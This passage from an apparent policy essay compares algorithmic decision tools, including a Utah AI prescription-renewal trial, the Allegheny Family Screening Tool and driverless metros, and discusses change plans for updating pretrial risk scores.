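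A review of 250 patients is also too small to reveal much about rare dangers. If the doctors found no dangerous renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (3 divided by 250, at 95% confidence). The evidence that impressed state officials beforehand was even weaker for this purpose, because it involved a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug for another three months. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes it as a company study of urgent-care cases, in which the AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians four times out of five and a matching treatment plan in 99% of cases.

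Whether a prescription can be renewed safely depends on what has changed since the last one. A blood-pressure drug that was safe last year may be dangerous for a patient who is now pregnant. A patient who wants the drug has a reason to leave something out, although, unlike a defendant, he is the one harmed if the software relies on his answers. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the trial should require access to the patient's existing health records (*Policy Memorandum* (2026)). The state's medical licensing board had written to the office about the trial in April, and clinicians responsible for licensing said that the trial had blindsided them (Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026)).

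### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Child protection is the closest parallel to criminal justice because an agency forecasts what will happen in a family, its intervention can change the outcome, and its records depend on whom officials already watch. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has scored reports of child abuse and neglect since August 2016. Hotline staff see the score and decide whether to send an investigator.

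The county has changed the tool several times. The first version ran until November 2018, and the second changed the inputs, the statistical method and the policies on using the score, according to *Methodology V2* (2019), a report by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS). The second version predicted whether a child would later enter foster care. The current DHS page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of "experiencing harm within two years". Foster care placement and harm are different outcomes, because some children suffer harm that nobody reports, and one official may place a child in foster care whom another would have left at home.

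Foster care placement is a worse target for prediction than rearrest in one respect, because the child protection system itself decides whether it happens. Suppose 10% of children with a certain record enter foster care, and the county then decides to keep more families together, which lowers the figure to 7%. A tool trained on the earlier cases now overstates the risk of placement, though the children are in as much danger as before. If the county retrains the tool, its scores will be correct for placements under the new policy, but staff could mistake the lower scores for an improvement in the children's safety.

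The records come from the county's data warehouse, which combines information from many public services. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks objected that such data describe families who rely on public services in far more detail than those who pay for private ones. If a mother sees a therapist at a public clinic, for example, the data include a record that they might not contain if she paid for a private therapist. The tool's critics see the same feedback loop as in patrol data, where past attention from officials leads to more attention.

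The best evidence on the tool's effects is a Stanford University study, which the county summarises in Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024). It compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool was in use with about 20,000 reported after October 2019. The share of reports that led to an investigation rose by only 2 percentage points, but investigations shifted from low-scoring children to high-scoring ones. The study used reports of abuse as a comparison group because Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every such report, so the tool could not affect those decisions. Staff do have discretion over reports of neglect, truancy and similar concerns.

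After the tool arrived, the share of investigations that led to services fell by 20% in the discretionary cases and by 18% in the mandatory ones, so other changes in county policy were probably responsible. Without the comparison group, the fall could have been wrongly attributed to the tool. Removals of children from their homes showed a statistically significant fall in the discretionary cases but not in the mandatory ones. The county treats this as a sign that the tool may have helped, but the difference between a significant result and an insignificant one may itself be due to chance. The researchers also had to allow for the pandemic and for the county's updates to the tool. Updating a tool makes it more current but gives evaluators less time to study each version.

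The findings on race seem to conflict. The county reports that the gap between Black and white children narrowed by 32% for investigations and disappeared for removals, but neither change was statistically significant. The gap in cases opened for services narrowed by a statistically significant 92%. A separate study of the same county by Rittenhouse and colleagues found significant reductions in all three gaps, and a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado found that it halved the gap in investigations. But Cheng and colleagues (2022), who studied four years of decisions by the Allegheny hotline, found that the gap in investigations would have been 20 percentage points if staff had followed the tool alone, compared with 9 points under the decisions staff actually made.

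Both findings can be true because they are based on different comparisons. Suppose the gap was 13 points before the tool (an invented figure), 9 with the tool and staff together, and 20 with the tool alone. Introducing the tool would then have reduced the gap, but automating the decision would have more than doubled the remaining gap. The favourable evaluations therefore support the tool as the county uses it, but they are not evidence for removing the staff.

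In the first version, the live system calculated some inputs incorrectly, so hotline staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. The screeners had heard the caller's account and could see other records about the family, so they could check the score against other information. This is better evidence for human review than anything from the courts or VioGén. But the staff did not repair the fault, which required someone to compare the live inputs with the correct ones.

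Staff who override a tool can also damage its data. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, cite research in which child welfare workers who distrusted a tool changed the inputs to get the score they wanted. To a manager, these workers would appear to agree with the tool, and a program retrained on their inputs would learn from false information.

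Moon and colleagues tested whether language models could track the progress of cases from a Canadian agency's notes. The models could help workers notice gaps, such as a goal nobody had followed up, but they missed developments that took a social worker's judgement to recognise. The study used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that the agency could run on its own computers. Stronger models might do better, but they would still depend on what caseworkers chose to write down.

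Families have little chance to correct a mistake because, the Pulitzer Center reports, they and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores. But abandoning the tool would not end risk scoring. About two-thirds of US states use a version of Structured Decision Making, a checklist that staff fill in by hand, according to Allegheny County DHS (2024). A checklist can also go out of date, and it is harder to check if nobody keeps the answers.

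### How metros run without drivers

Driverless metros have run since at least 1983, when Lille opened one. Paris had converted its oldest line, opened in 1900, by the end of 2012. On these lines, software starts and stops the trains, keeps them apart and opens the doors, so no staff are needed on board.

Driverless trains became possible decades before driverless cars because engineers changed the surroundings as well as the train. The track runs through tunnels or behind fences and has no road crossings. In Paris, doors along the platform edge open only when a train is standing behind them, so the software does not have to predict whether a passenger will step onto the track. The signalling system tracks the position of every train. If it loses track of one, it can stop the trains and wait. This is inconvenient but usually safe, whereas a court has no equally safe way to pause.

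Control over driverless trains is never complete. Vancouver's SkyTrain has no platform doors on its older lines and relies on sensors to detect objects on the track. Snow and ice can trigger the sensors, so in bad winter weather the operator puts attendants on trains to keep them moving. In Yokohama in 2019, a driverless train set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the motors from receiving the signal to change direction. Engineers could find the fault and fix it on every train, because wiring does not react to a repair in the way defendants can react to a change in policy.

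Metros are fully automated only in the narrow sense that trains run without a driver at the front, and they can still have many staff. Controllers watch the line and talk to passengers, technicians maintain the trains and sensors, and managers decide how often trains run and how much delay to accept for safety.

Courts can also control a defendant's surroundings, but mainly by detaining him. Detention makes it almost certain that he will appear in court, but does so by taking away the freedom that the hearing is supposed to protect. Reminders and lifts to court are less restrictive ways to make attendance more predictable, and a court that provided them might have less need to forecast whether a defendant will appear.

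### Seven kinds of decision compared

The table applies the five questions to each field. It uses sepsis alerts as the health care example because eye screening would look more like a camera fine.

| Decision | Rule or forecast? | Does the target stay stable? | Is the outcome seen soon, for everyone? | Is an error cheap to reverse? | Who changes the rule, and how fast does the system follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
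| Pretrial detention | Forecast of conduct | No | Often months later, only for people released | No | Legislators and courts; a learned score waits for new outcomes |
| Patrol allocation | Forecast of crime | No | Within days, but partly only where police look | The patrol is; a wrongful stop is not | Police chiefs; patrols move at once, the records slowly |
| Camera fines | Rule | Yes | At once, for every car recorded | Usually | Legislators and road authorities; at once, if camera and sign agree |
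| Benefits | Mostly rule | The rule does; earnings and households change | Staff can check past facts within weeks | Only if people are not made to pay first | Legislators; at once for fixed rules, not for discretion |
| Health care (sepsis alerts) | Forecast of illness | Partly | Within days, but only for cases doctors treat | A false alarm is; a missed case is not | Hospitals and makers; after local tuning and tests |
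| Child protection | Forecast of harm or foster care | No | Up to two years later, and only what officials learn | No | Legislators and county managers; a rebuild and new tests |
| Driverless metros | Rule, in controlled surroundings | Mostly | At once, along the whole line | A needless stop is; a crash is not | Operators and safety regulators; after testing |

Most of these are differences of degree. A hospital learns of sepsis outcomes faster than a court learns of rearrests, and it can correct a threshold sooner. But both have to collect outcomes, allow for the effects of their own actions and decide how many false alarms to accept. With enough data and money, a court could narrow the gap by texting defendants, following their cases closely and testing its tool every few months.

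Decisions about settled facts differ in kind from decisions that depend on what someone will do. Damage to a retina, like a speeding offence, has already happened, even if it takes time to detect. When a judge considers whether a defendant will attend his next court date, the defendant may still change his mind and the court may help him attend, so better cameras or records cannot turn the forecast into a measurement.

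The services also differ in whom an intervention is meant to benefit. A hospital that wrongly suspects sepsis gives a patient an unnecessary blood test for that patient's own sake. A court that wrongly detains a defendant, or an agency that wrongly removes a child, imposes the harm mainly to protect someone else. These errors need different justifications even if they are equally common. A false-alarm rate of 74%, which Wong and colleagues found at the best of their sites, can therefore be tolerable on a ward but would be hard to defend for decisions to detain people.

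### Whether a court could use a change plan

A change plan for a pretrial tool could allow a yearly recalibration and perhaps new weights for the existing inputs, but not new inputs or a new threshold. Before each update, the agency would test the old and new versions on recently released defendants, check the results for each racial group, and keep the old version ready in case the new one failed. Because everyone would know the test before seeing the result, it would be harder for the agency to pick whichever model suited it. A plan could also have saved time with PATTERN, where officials had to agree on a method after the consultants had found the errors.

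The plan would need to limit how much a program can change scores on its own. Suppose the program can move the average score by up to 5 percentage points a year, and the rate of missed court dates appears to fall from 30% to 20%. The program would stop and refer the change to a person. The fall might be due to reminders, in which case the correction should go ahead, or to a clerk's office that has stopped recording missed dates, in which case the old scores may still be right.

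Even a simple recalibration can change policy, as it did for the ten defendants, none of whom still reached the old threshold afterwards. Under a medical plan, an update can count as technical if the device keeps its purpose and performs about as well as before or better. A justice plan would also have to state how many more or fewer people would be jailed as a result of the update, and who must agree to that change.

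The margin for acceptable loss is a similar problem. Fibresolve's test ruled out a drop of 10 percentage points or more. Suppose 800 of 1,000 defendants would come to court, and a new pretrial tool raises the share of them wrongly flagged by 10 percentage points. If the court acts on the flags, it detains 80 more people unnecessarily. A statistician can design a test for any margin, but the court or legislature would have to choose a much smaller one and then find enough cases to test it.

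Two features of the medical system are harder to copy. The FDA judges a device before sale and can refuse the plan, but American courts have no such regulator for risk tools. The EU's AI Act comes closer, because it will not require a new assessment for changes the provider planned in advance. The US statute also requires a device to remain safe and effective even if the maker never uses the plan. A pretrial tool that nobody updates cannot meet that condition for long, so its plan would need an expiry date after which the court must stop using the old scores.

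Change plans would suit slow drift that courts can measure, such as a gradual fall in missed court dates among people they release, but not a reform like ending money bail, which changes who is released and what judges must decide. In medicine, a change of that size would probably count as a new intended use, and the maker would have to apply again. Courts using change plans would also still not know how the people they detain would have behaved if released.
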